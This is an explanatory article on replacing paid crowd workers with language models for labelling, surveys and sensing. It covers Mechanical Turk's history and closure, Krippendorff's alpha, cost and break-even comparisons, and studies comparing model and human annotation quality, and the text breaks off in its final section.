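# Replacing Human Crowd Workers with AI Agents in Data Collection and Sensing: Gains, Data Quality and Accountability

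## Crowd work and what it means to replace the worker

Crowd work is paid work that a company or researcher splits into small tasks and offers online to a large number of people, who earn a set fee for each task. A task might be to name the colour of a car in a photo, decide whether two listings in a web shop describe the same kettle, or fill in a questionnaire. The people who do the tasks, called crowd workers, usually have no employment contract. The companies, researchers and agencies that post the tasks and use the results are called requesters. For about twenty years, requesters have used crowd work for survey answers, content moderation and labelled examples to train machine-learning systems. Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to respond to requests, can now do much of the same work. Requesters who use them instead of crowd workers may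 save time and money, but the results may not be the same.

### Origins

Around 2000, Amazon was expanding beyond books, and its site had accumulated tens of thousands of duplicate product pages. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, its engineers tried to write software to find them but gave up, calling the problem "insurmountable". A person could spot a duplicate at a glance, but it was hard to get enough people to look. Venky Harinarayan, a manager at the company, patented a "hybrid machine/human computing arrangement" in which a central computer would divide the site into small portions, such as 100 pages of can openers, send each to somebody over the internet and collect the results. The system worked well enough inside Amazon that Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, decided to sell it to others.

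The public version opened on 2 November 2005 as Amazon Mechanical Turk, run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm. It was named after a chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, which had a human chess master hidden in its cabinet. AWS's launch notice, *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), promoted the service as a reversal of roles in which a computer program could ask a person to do a task and get the result back. AWS called this "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", which was a fair description of the engineering. To the requester, a worker looked much like any other software that takes a question and returns an answer, which is partly why a language model can so easily take the worker's place.

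### How a task ran

AWS's *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts* gives the example of a requester with 10,000 images to sort, who would make each image a separate task. Amazon called such a task a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Each was small enough to finish in a web browser, and hundreds of workers could do these tasks at once. For each batch, the requester set the fee, the time limit and the number of workers who would do each task, and could restrict the work to people in certain places or with a good record. A worker accepted a task from the list, did it and submitted the answer.

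Any one worker might hurry, guess or misread the instructions, so a careful requester had several people do the same item and let software compare their answers. AWS's *HIT Review Policies*, written for an older version of the service, contains a worked example with three workers and four questions, apparently about a piece of clothing:

| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Answer kept |
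|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat | sweater | coat | coat (2 of 3) |
| B | blue | blue | green | blue (2 of 3) |
| C | large | large | large | large (3 of 3) |
| D | Furry | fur | furr | none |

Question D has no winner because the software compared the answers as strings of characters, and three workers typed what was evidently the same observation in three different ways. The software also scored each worker by the share of settled questions on which they had sided with the majority. Worker 1 gets 100%, and workers 2 and 3 get 66% each. A requester could use these scores to approve everybody above one threshold, reject everybody below another, or send a task with too little agreement to one more worker. AWS's *Review Policy Use Cases* describes a cheaper variant that starts with two workers for each product and adds a third only if the two disagree about its category.

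If the requester in the clothing example had set the rejection threshold at 70%, workers 2 and 3 would have earned nothing because each disagreed with the majority once. The software could check answers only against the majority, so if the coat really was green, worker 3 lost the point for a correct answer. Voting works when most workers are right on most items and make their mistakes on different items.

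Workers were paid after the requester approved their work. Under the rules in Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject a submitted task, and a worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester. Amazon took no part in the decision. The requester owned the submitted answers. If the requester did nothing, the system approved the work automatically, by default after the full 30 days. Workers considered this a very long wait, according to *Basics of how to be a good requester*, a guide from the workers' advocacy group Turkopticon.

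The fee for a task is a poor guide to hourly pay, because workers also spend time looking for tasks, doing tasks that requesters reject and starting tasks they never submit. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) includes that time. Its logs cover 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers who chose to install a browser plug-in. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more of the work.

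### Measuring agreement

A vote settles the label for one item, but the requester also needs to know whether the whole set of labels is fit for use. A label is the category or score that an annotator, either a person or a machine, gives to an item. The written rules for assigning labels are called the codebook. A natural first check is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree, but this figure can be very misleading when one category is rare.

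Suppose two annotators read 100 texts and mark whether each contains a threat. Both say yes to 5 texts, both say no to 85, and they disagree on the other 10. Their 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly every label is a no, and two people who said no nearly all the time would agree on nearly every text even if they hadn't read any of them.

Krippendorff's alpha takes this into account. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, devised it for content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, speeches and the like. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

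alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement here is 10 texts in 100, or 0.10. To find the disagreement that chance would produce, put all 200 labels, two for each text, into one pool. The 5 texts with a double yes supply 10 yes labels and the 10 split texts supply another 10, so the pool holds 20 yes labels and 180 no labels. Now draw two labels at random. The probability that they differ is

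2 × 20 × 180 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.181

and alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.181, which comes to about 0.45. In other words, the annotators disagreed a little more than half as often as random labels would have. The weakness is all in the category that the requester cares about: of the 20 yes labels, only 10 have a matching yes from the other annotator.

Other sets of labels with the same 90% agreement give quite different values of alpha. If the annotators had both said yes to 45 texts, both said no to another 45, and disagreed on the remaining 10, alpha would be 0.80. If the first annotator had labeled 10 texts as threats and the second had answered no every time, they would still have agreed on 90 texts, but alpha would be −0.05.

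An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means the labels agree no more than they would by chance. The alpha a project needs depends on how the data will be used. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people judged how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances. Alpha was 0.76, which Hayes and Krippendorff call modest, and they warn that a project with a minimum of 0.80 would be in serious trouble with such data. By that standard, 0.45 is poor. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend alpha over other measures partly because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which suits crowd work, where each worker sees only some of the items.

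Agreement between annotators means little unless they work independently. Alpha measures whether other annotators would reproduce the labels. A high alpha does not show that the labels are correct, since two people with the same misconception agree perfectly.

### Labels, answers and readings

Amazon's Mechanical Turk homepage advertised data validation, content moderation and survey participation side by side, and the software handled all three as forms to fill in. But requesters got very different things from workers in each kind of task, so replacing the worker with a machine would mean something different in each.

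In labelling tasks, workers describe an item they are given. They might say whether the car in a photo is red, judge whether a listing is a duplicate, or transcribe a recording. A correct label is equally useful whoever gave it, so a requester loses nothing by replacing the worker with a machine that is right as often and whose errors do no more damage. Requesters can test whether a machine meets this standard, at least where people can determine the right label. That is often difficult. For example, whether a comment is offensive depends on the codebook and on the reader.

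When workers answer a question about themselves, such as how worried they are about losing their job, no codebook can make an answer wrong, provided they understood the question and answered sincerely. If 60 of 100 workers are worried and 40 are not, that split is the finding, and keeping only the majority answer would discard it. A language model can answer the same question, and its answer may match what a particular person would have said. The model has then correctly predicted that person's answer, but confirming this requires asking real people.

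Sensing, also called participatory sensing or crowdsensing, means collecting measurements or observations of places from people who carry phones or instruments. They might record the noise level at a junction at eight on a Tuesday morning, or whether a bus shelter has a broken pane today. Each reading applies to a particular place and time, so two different noise readings may both be right if a lorry passed between them, and nobody can go back to take a missing one. A model can estimate the missing value from earlier readings or from neighbouring streets, which is good enough for some purposes, but a person or device still had to be there to take the readings it uses. Mechanical Turk was never well suited to this kind of work because its tasks are designed for a web browser.

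Real projects mix the three kinds of task. A resident who photographs a pothole is sensing, and whoever grades its severity from the photograph is labelling, so a city might keep the residents and give the grading to a model. A small change of wording can also change the kind of task. "Does this comment break the rules below?" asks for a label, while "Does this comment offend you?" asks for the worker's own reaction. A requester who averages replies to the second question as if they answered the first has misunderstood the data, whether people or machines supplied it.

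### What takes the worker's place

In the simplest form of labeling with a language model, the requester's software sends the model the codebook and one text, and the model returns a category in a single step. An LLM agent is a large language model set up to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a survey form. The software around the model gives it the instructions, and the model writes an action, such as a search for the product named in a listing. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model submits a final answer. An agent can therefore do a task in the same form a worker would have seen, including web pages and buttons. It also has more chances to go wrong, since a bad search at the start can spoil everything after it.

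Full replacement means that the requester gives the work to a model or an agent and no person does it. This can apply to part of a dataset. AWS's *create_labeling_job* describes an automated labelling option in which the system determined, for each item, whether a machine could label it or a human worker had to. Replacement was complete for the items the machine labelled, and the saving depended on how many there were.

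When a model assists a crowd worker, the worker stays in the job. The model proposes a label that the worker accepts or corrects, or drafts a transcript that the worker repairs. The worker's judgement is then no longer independent of the model's. Two workers who have seen the same suggestion are also no longer independent of each other, as alpha requires them to be.

Some workers also use AI without disclosing it, giving the task to a model and submitting the output as their own. Amazon's rules were against this. The company capped how many tasks a worker could do in a day, partly to stop robots and scripts and to ensure that workers used what its *FAQs* called their "independent, human judgement". But workers paid per task benefit from finishing faster, and a 2023 Swiss study cited in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) estimated that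 as many as 46% of workers used AI.

The same model could produce the same answer under all three arrangements. A requester who chose the model knows which one it was and can test it, rerun it or drop it, but one who paid for human labels and unknowingly received machine ones can do none of this. That requester may also use the labels as the human standard for testing a model, and the test then compares a model with itself. The vote also fails as a safeguard, because three workers who paste an item into the same model can easily return matching answers and get a perfect agreement score.

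### The end of Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk became one source of training data for machine-learning researchers. On its homepage, Amazon quoted an engineering director at the Allen Institute for AI, who said the institute used the platform to build datasets that teach models common sense. In 2018 AWS tried to reposition Mechanical Turk as a labelling tool within SageMaker, its machine-learning service, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Amazon's documentation listed a workforce of more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, though this was never a count of active workers.

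On 30 July 2026, Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers and told existing users that the change would not affect them. In a note added to *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, AWS committed to maintaining security and availability but said it planned no new features. On 25 August, Amazon announced that it would shut down the whole service. Only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner announcing the shutdown, and most of the others heard from each other, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last submitted tasks, after which approval was automatic, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) on the closure.

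Amazon gave no specific reason for the shutdown. Its notice mentions only regular evaluations of its programs and a decision "following an assessment". The Next Web argued that the service existed because some jobs were easy for people and hard for machines, and that this gap has closed. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) also discussed the decision alongside AI's progress on simple data tasks. That progress may well be part of the reason, but this is an inference from the timing and from what models can do, and Amazon has not confirmed it.

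Krista Pawloski, who began working on Mechanical Turk in 2008 and now organises with Turkopticon, gave the broadcaster CNBC a different account. She said the platform had been in decline for years because Amazon put fewer resources into it and workers moved to new rivals. The rivals named in both articles, Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, recruit people. The Next Web reports that the market for labelled data has grown and that the newer firms sell curated workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks at a few cents each.

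The two accounts are compatible. Models could have taken over much of the cheapest labelling while demand for human work moved to firms that vet their workers or hire specialists. Measuring how much each contributed would require yearly counts of the tasks requesters posted, broken down by type, and as of August Amazon had not even said how many workers were still active. The closure is good evidence that Amazon no longer considered its large microtask marketplace worth running, but it is only weak evidence that machines now do the workers' tasks and doesn't show how well they do them.

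## What is saved, and who gains

Requesters replace crowd workers with models mainly because models are cheap. Their savings depend on the size of the project and on how much they still pay people to check the models' labels.

### A priced comparison

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, calculated what human and machine labels cost for the same task. They collected 467,660 comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and removed duplicates, strings of emoji and other unusable material. A language model, Llama, then picked out the 25,974 comments that dealt with immigration. The annotator had to decide whether each comment was hostile to immigrants or only, say, critical of immigration policy.

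Six German speakers, recruited through the platform Prolific, labelled 5,000 of the comments. An earlier trial with the single question "Is this comment anti-immigrant?" had produced very low agreement, so the researchers instead asked whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Agreement was still modest, with an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49. A single worker labelled each of 3,800 comments, which became training examples. Three or six workers labelled each of the other 1,200, and their majority vote became the reference label for judging everything else. An outside expert relabelled 120 of these 1,200 comments and agreed with the majority on 88%.

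The researchers had Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each answer the same two questions about all 25,974 comments. Qwen3.5 has downloadable weights, and they ran it on their own hardware.

The labels were meant for training classifiers, small programs that learn from labelled examples and can then sort new comments at almost no cost. The researchers compared seven training conditions with four kinds of classifier, training each ten times. In two of the conditions, the classifier selected up to 530 comments for labelling, a method called active learning. The table gives the costs and results for one of the four classifiers, ModernGBERT, with GPT-5.2 as the machine labeller. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed comments and false alarms, and gives the rarer hostile category the same weight as the other.

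| Training labels | Human cost | Machine cost | Score, human labels | Score, machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530, chosen by the classifier | $44 | $0.57 | 0.703 | 0.714 |
| 530, chosen at random | $44 | $0.57 | 0.677 | 0.699 |
| 3,800 | $316 | $4.10 | 0.726 | 0.760 |
| 24,774 | none | $28 | none | 0.771 |

The largest machine set, priced at $29 in some passages of the paper, cost about a tenth as much as the 3,800 human labels and trained a better classifier. Two of the other three classifiers also did better with it, by 0.024 and 0.027, while german-bert scored 0.718 with it and 0.740 with the human labels. With 3,800 labels from each source, ModernGBERT did better with the machine's and the other three scored almost the same either way. Per label, GPT-5.2's work was therefore about as useful for training as a single worker's, and the larger quantity usually helped. Qwen3.5's full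 set produced classifiers roughly level with the human-trained ones. Active learning, which is meant to get more from a small budget for human labels, did not reliably beat random selection.

Classifiers trained on machine labels made a larger share of their errors at high confidence than those trained on human labels. A classifier attaches a probability to each decision, and moderation systems often use it to choose which comments a person should review. If a platform sent a moderator every comment for which this probability was 90% or lower, 2% to 14% of the errors would escape review with classifiers trained on human labels, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's full set and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Some of this difference may come from the sheer number of training labels. A platform that saves money on labels may have to spend some of it on reviewing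 more comments.

The result also concerns labels used to train a classifier, and training tolerates a good deal of noise in individual labels. When GPT-5.2 marked one of the 5,000 comments as hostile, the human label matched only 61% of the time. The classifier scores therefore don't show that the labels are good enough for a requester who wants to delete or count the hostile comments. The study covered only one task in one language, and the researchers had enriched the test set using an earlier round of GPT-5.2 labels.

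### Where the saving runs out

The paper's price for human labelling, 8.3 cents per comment, is the total bill of $416 divided by 5,000 comments. But many comments had three or six labels, and the workers gave 8,150 judgements in all, so each judgement cost about 5.1 cents. At that price, the 3,800 training labels cost $194 and the 1,200 test comments cost $222. A project that trained on machine labels would still need the human-labelled test comments to check whether its classifiers worked. It would spend $250 in total instead of $416, a saving of 40%, because the tenfold price difference applies only to the training labels.

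Larger projects save more. For all 25,974 comments, human labels would cost $2,161 at the paper's average price, or $1,326 with one worker per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled them for $28. Suppose the requester also pays for a validation sample, a random subset that people label so that the requester can measure and correct the model's errors. With 500 comments and three workers on each, the sample costs about $77 whatever the size of the project. The requester breaks even at the number of comments N where

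N × $0.051 = N × $0.001 + $77

which is about 1,530 comments.

| Comments | One human label each | Machine labels and validation sample | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $51 | $78 | −$27 |
| 1,530 | $78 | $78 | $0 |
| 5,000 | $255 | $82 | $173 (68%) |
| 25,974 | $1,326 | $105 | $1,221 (92%) |

The machine accounts for so little of the total cost that the break-even point stays at about three times the size of the validation sample, even if expensive experts provide the human labels. This slightly overstates the break-even point, because a careful all-human project would also pay for some duplicate labels to measure agreement.

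Projects that look for something rare need more human checking. About a fifth of the test comments in the TikTok study were hostile. If the share were 2%, a random sample of 500 would contain about 10 hostile comments, too few to estimate how many the model misses. To get 100, the requester would need human labels for about 5,000 comments, costing $766. The saving on the full corpus would fall to about 40%, and a project with fewer than about 15,000 comments would save nothing.

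Staff time can matter more to the total cost than human or model labels. Hakimi and colleagues left out design costs because they were similar for the workers and the model, whose prompt reused the workers' guidelines word for word. One extra eight-hour day of prompt testing, at an assumed $30 an hour, would have raised the model's break-even point with the 500-comment sample from 1,530 comments to about 6,300.

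### Time, scale and other gains

The six workers logged 26 hours in total. At the pace of the main round, labelling the full corpus once would have taken them about 70 hours, or 12 hours each. OpenAI's discounted batch service returns its results within 24 hours. A requester who already had six qualified workers might therefore have waited a day or two longer for their labels than for the batch service, though finding and testing workers also takes time.

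The savings were much larger at the filtering stage because of its scale. Llama went through 277,902 comments in 33 minutes, on hardware that would cost about $6 to rent. At 5.1 cents a comment, human workers would have cost more than $14,000. The filtering question was simpler than the labelling task, so the human price would be lower, but few research projects could have paid even $7,000. To check whether the filter had thrown out relevant comments, the researchers gave 500 of the discarded comments to GPT-5.2, which found no relevant ones. They concede that a human check would have been stronger.

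A requester who uses a model can also change the codebook and label everything again for a few dollars. Hakimi and colleagues labelled the whole corpus four times, with different models and settings, which is good evidence that relabelling is cheap. GPT-5.2 marked 30.2% of the comments as hostile when it had to answer one overall question and 21.8% when it had to answer two, so the result can depend heavily on the prompt. The researchers ran each version only once, so the study does not show whether the same prompt would produce the same labels again. A requester who uses a company's hosted model also cannot repeat the work if the company withdraws that model.

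Unlike models, people presumably tire after reading hostile comments for three hours, but the TikTok study offers no sign that this harmed the labels. It dropped one of its eight recruits for failing attention checks at the start, and the six who stayed passed every check in the three-hour main round. Those checks only catch workers who have stopped reading, so they could have missed a slow drift in judgement. Labels from longer shifts may well be worse.

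The case for sparing people from disturbing material is stronger, because their exposure to it is well documented. Krista Pawloski, the Turkopticon organiser, recalls in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an article for the magazine In These Times, that tasks to train YouTube's moderation system exposed many workers to hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings. Hakimi and colleagues give reduced exposure as a motive for their work and cite research on the psychological risks, but they did not measure any effect on their own workers. In the break-even example, people would read 500 comments instead of 25,974. The remaining workers may face a worse mix, however, if requesters select hostile or difficult items for them, as the researchers did when they enriched the human sample.

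### Who keeps the money

Prolific took a quarter of the $416 in the TikTok study as its fee, and the workers received the rest. If the same split applied to the full corpus, workers would earn about $995 of the $1,326 and Prolific would take $331. With machine labels and the 500-comment sample, the workers' share would drop to $57 and Prolific's to $19, while OpenAI would receive $28. The requester would keep the other $1,221.

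Workers lose that $995 only if the requester would otherwise have hired them. Many requesters would have labelled a smaller sample, as these researchers did, so they gain more data by using a model.

Research on freelancers suggests that AI has displaced some workers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reviews several such studies. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding jobs open to automation fell by 21% relative to those for more manual jobs. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest declines in short-term jobs. In fields where AI complements the worker, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. These studies did not measure the effect on microtasks, which may be larger because microtasks are shorter and simpler than most freelance jobs.

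Former Mechanical Turk workers describe losing an income that was low but hard to replace. Krystal Kauffman writes in Tech Policy Press that she turned to the platform in 2015, after an illness meant she had to work from home, and that it became her full-time job. She says the work was marketed to single parents, carers and disabled people, who needed flexible hours and faced barriers to ordinary employment. Pawloski started tagging photos for extra cash while on maternity leave, and also came to depend on the work full time.

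Besides wages, workers lost shared knowledge, much of which has little use without the platform. Pawloski writes that they had found each other on forums and shared warnings about bad requesters, and that Turkopticon collected more than half a million reviews and helped over 1,000 people reverse mistaken suspensions. *‘Losing a piece of my life’* (Schlosser, 2026) describes nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums before the closure.

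Kauffman and Pawloski are organisers who relied on the platform for years, and their experience may not be typical of people who did a few surveys a month. If, as Pawloski says, Mechanical Turk was already losing out to rivals, AI did not cause all of their losses.

### The move to specialists

One of those rivals is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 that recruits people to train and test AI models. Its contractors, who include lawyers, doctors and financial analysts, write tasks from their own professions and grade a model's answers against detailed criteria. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, reported for Fortune that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. An AI interviews applicants, and Mercor's staff then review the interviews.

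The pay is far above what Mechanical Turk workers earned. Mercor advertises an average of $90 an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering $400 to civil rights attorneys. But a high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (*The work of helping AI destroy work*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). That is about $133 each, or an hour and a half of work at the advertised average. In November, the company's chief executive said its network had more than five million experts (Foody, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). If the number working each day is still near 30,000, fewer than one in a hundred of those experts has paid work on a given day.

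Some of the work also looks similar to crowd work. Angelo found postings paying $10 to $150 an hour and mentions a contractor with a background in news and marketing who transcribes what happens in videos and rates their quality. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project with thousands of contractors who were earning $21 an hour, then offered them similar work at $16, according to a Business Insider report cited in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). Former crowd workers could do jobs like these, but there seems to be no count of how many have found them.

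Mercor's revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about two-thirds of it went to contractors, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and relayed in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Investors have also gained, as the November funding round valued the company at $20 billion, twice its value a year before.

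It is uncertain how long the specialists' work will last. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build AI models, and any of them could cut its spending or bring the work in-house. Some researchers expect simulated software to replace part of the human feedback. A model practises a task in the simulation, and the program checks the result. Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds such simulations, in July 2026.

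## What counts as a correct label

The claim that a model labels better than crowd workers usually means that its labels matched a set of reference labels more often than theirs did. Reference labels, which usually come from people, are the standard for the comparison. The claim assumes that the reference labels are right and that matching them is what the requester needs, but either assumption can be wrong.

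### The 2023 comparison

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made an early version of the claim in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*. They gave the same codebook to trained political science students, Mechanical Turk workers and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The texts were 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how online platforms moderate content. Annotators decided whether a text was relevant, which topic it covered, how it framed the issue, and whether it favoured repealing Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The Mechanical Turk workers all had Amazon's "Master" status and an approval rate above 90%.

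On average across the tasks, the model matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the workers did. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. The model's absolute accuracy was uneven, ranging from 59% to 83% on the relevance question across the four sets of texts. *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, a follow-up with newer models, cited the 2023 result as having already answered the question of whether to use crowd workers.

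Accuracy in this study meant agreement with the students. Gilardi and colleagues counted only texts that two students had labeled the same way. Two students agreed 79% of the time on average, so about a fifth of the labels were dropped, presumably including many of the hardest. This makes the remaining reference labels more trustworthy, but it also means the accuracy figures describe the easier part of the material.

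They also found that two labels for the same text matched 56% of the time for workers and 91% or 97% of the time for the model, depending on how much randomness they allowed in its output. Both machine labels came from the same model with the same prompt, so the high figures show that the model labels consistently, which it would also do if it misread the text.

### When the reference labels are wrong

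Suppose 10% of a requester's reference labels for a set of yes-or-no items are wrong. An annotator who is right every time would match only 90% of the labels, while one who repeats every error in them would match 100% and appear more accurate. This amount of disagreement is realistic. In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, a model that always gave the same answer as the outside expert would have scored 88%.

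Wrong reference labels do not automatically favour the model, however. If an annotator's errors are unrelated to those in the reference and its true accuracy is *a*, its expected match with a reference that is wrong on a share *e* of yes-or-no items is

match = *e* + *a* × (1 − 2*e*)

Random mistakes in the reference make differences between annotators look smaller. With *e* at 10%, a true gap of 25 points would show up as a gap of 20. Mistakes in the reference could explain the model's lead over crowd workers only if the model tended to make the same mistakes as the students, or if the workers were right where the students were wrong.

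Who supplies the reference labels also matters. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* suggests that the choice between experts and crowd workers may depend on whether the answer is visible in the wording or readers must infer it. In a medical record, the words "because of" can identify the cause of a disease clearly enough for a non-expert. Many political concepts are harder to identify from the wording, and even careful readers may disagree about them.

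### Fourteen political science tasks

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did not treat any one group's labels as the truth. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning or gun control, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 random texts from each study's material. Thirteen models and three human coders then decided whether the concept applied to each text. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The coders used the same codebooks as the models and did not discuss difficult cases.

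Agreement among the three coders varied widely by task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where the coders agreed no more than chance would predict. The researchers split the tasks into two groups of seven at an alpha of 0.4.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the human coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and coders, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
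| Models' match with one coder when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with one coder when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

Every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Model labels also differed more often on texts where the coders disagreed. In the more reliable tasks, two model labels picked at random would differ 7.5% of the time on texts where the coders were unanimous and 25% of the time where they were split.

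One of the contested texts is a speech about the Maldives that describes climate change as a threat to the survival of the country's people. The codebook question was whether the text framed climate change as an international security threat, and existential harm was listed as a borderline case. Either answer is defensible, so if the reference label is yes and the model's label is no, counting the difference as a model error is arbitrary.

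Readers can also disagree about a text because it is difficult, even if an expert would know the right answer. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists for two of the tasks and gave them 20 texts per task, half with the most agreement among models and half with the least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. With two possible answers, random guesses would agree 50% of the time, so expertise did not settle these cases. The check is small, but it supports ambiguity as an explanation.

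#### The crowd workers

The researchers also recruited 165 people in the United States through CloudResearch Connect. Each person labelled 20 texts from one task, and every task had at least ten people. To keep out workers who might hand the texts to a model, the survey blocked copying and pasting and included several bot checks.

The models agreed with the three coders more than the workers did, by 0.13 on the alpha scale. This fits the 2023 result and doesn't assume the coders are infallible. But the models' whole advantage in matching the specialists came from texts on which the models agreed with each other. On those texts, the models matched the specialists 90% of the time and the workers 68%. On the contested texts, the models matched them 56% of the time and the workers 66%, though there were only 20 such texts, too few to show that workers are better at hard cases.

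#### A clearer codebook

The coders' alpha was only about 0.27 on one task, identifying texts about an adversary's domestic politics. The researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the coders labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. Crowd workers agreed with each other more under the new codebook, but their agreement with the coders rose by only 5.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

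A requester who had tested a model with the old codebook might have blamed the model for disagreements that the instructions caused. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend coding a small random sample by hand, running several models, and having people review the texts on which the models disagree. The requester then revises the rules until further changes stop helping. Reviewing disagreements focuses people on the texts most likely to expose a gap in the codebook, but it will miss texts on which the models make the same error.

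#### Limits of the comparison

The three coders were the study's authors, doctoral students in political science, but they had no training or practice round for the individual tasks. A trained team would probably have agreed more, so the result doesn't show that models match trained coders. The coders also wrote the revised codebook and had already read the texts when they applied it, so some of their improvement may have come from familiarity. Most of the recent models improved too, without that advantage.

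The original codebooks for the 14 studies were mostly unavailable, so the researchers reconstructed them from the published articles with GPT-5.5's help. They repeated the exercise on three other studies with detailed codebooks. In one of these, alpha was 0.45 among the six original coders and about 0.44 between those coders and the best models. This is good evidence that the main finding does not depend on the researchers' own coding.

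The crowd result is harder to generalise because the workers saw only texts chosen for unusually high or low agreement among models. They might score differently on an ordinary sample.

### When neither people nor models agree

A model can match human agreement and still be of little use. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) studied how speakers in TED talks express opinions. Linguistics students decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, chose one or more categories: affect for feelings, judgement for assessments of people's behaviour, and appreciation for assessments of things. A senior linguist's labels for 440 sentences served as the reference for three models. The table gives the average alpha for each comparison.

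| | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and senior linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and senior linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Imamovic and colleagues concluded that neither the human nor the machine labels were reliable enough to train a classifier. The models were closer to the senior linguist than the students were in all three categories, so it is fair to say from the table that the models label better than trained students, but that is a poor reason to use their labels. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the second row measures agreement among the linguist and two students, which includes the students' disagreements with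 each other, while each model row compares only two annotators.

The annotators disagreed partly because of carelessness, tiredness or limited English, as none was a native speaker, and partly because the task was ambiguous. One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as appreciation, because the speaker is assessing a period of time, and another chose judgement, because "weird" usually describes people. The instructions also did not say whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. Since only one linguist supplied the reference labels, we cannot tell how often a second expert would have agreed with them. An alpha of 0.23 could therefore reflect the model's errors, the linguist's personal reading or both.

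### When agreement is the wrong goal

A reference can be free of errors and still measure the wrong thing. *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?* (Ferrazzo, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to repeat an experiment previously run with 34 people who spoke both Spanish and English. Participants read Spanish sentences containing an English noun, such as "plane", and chose either the masculine *el* or the feminine *la* to go before it. The reference was the gender of the noun's Spanish translation. For one group of objects whose Spanish names have a recognisably feminine form, people chose *la* 55% of the time and the model 88%.

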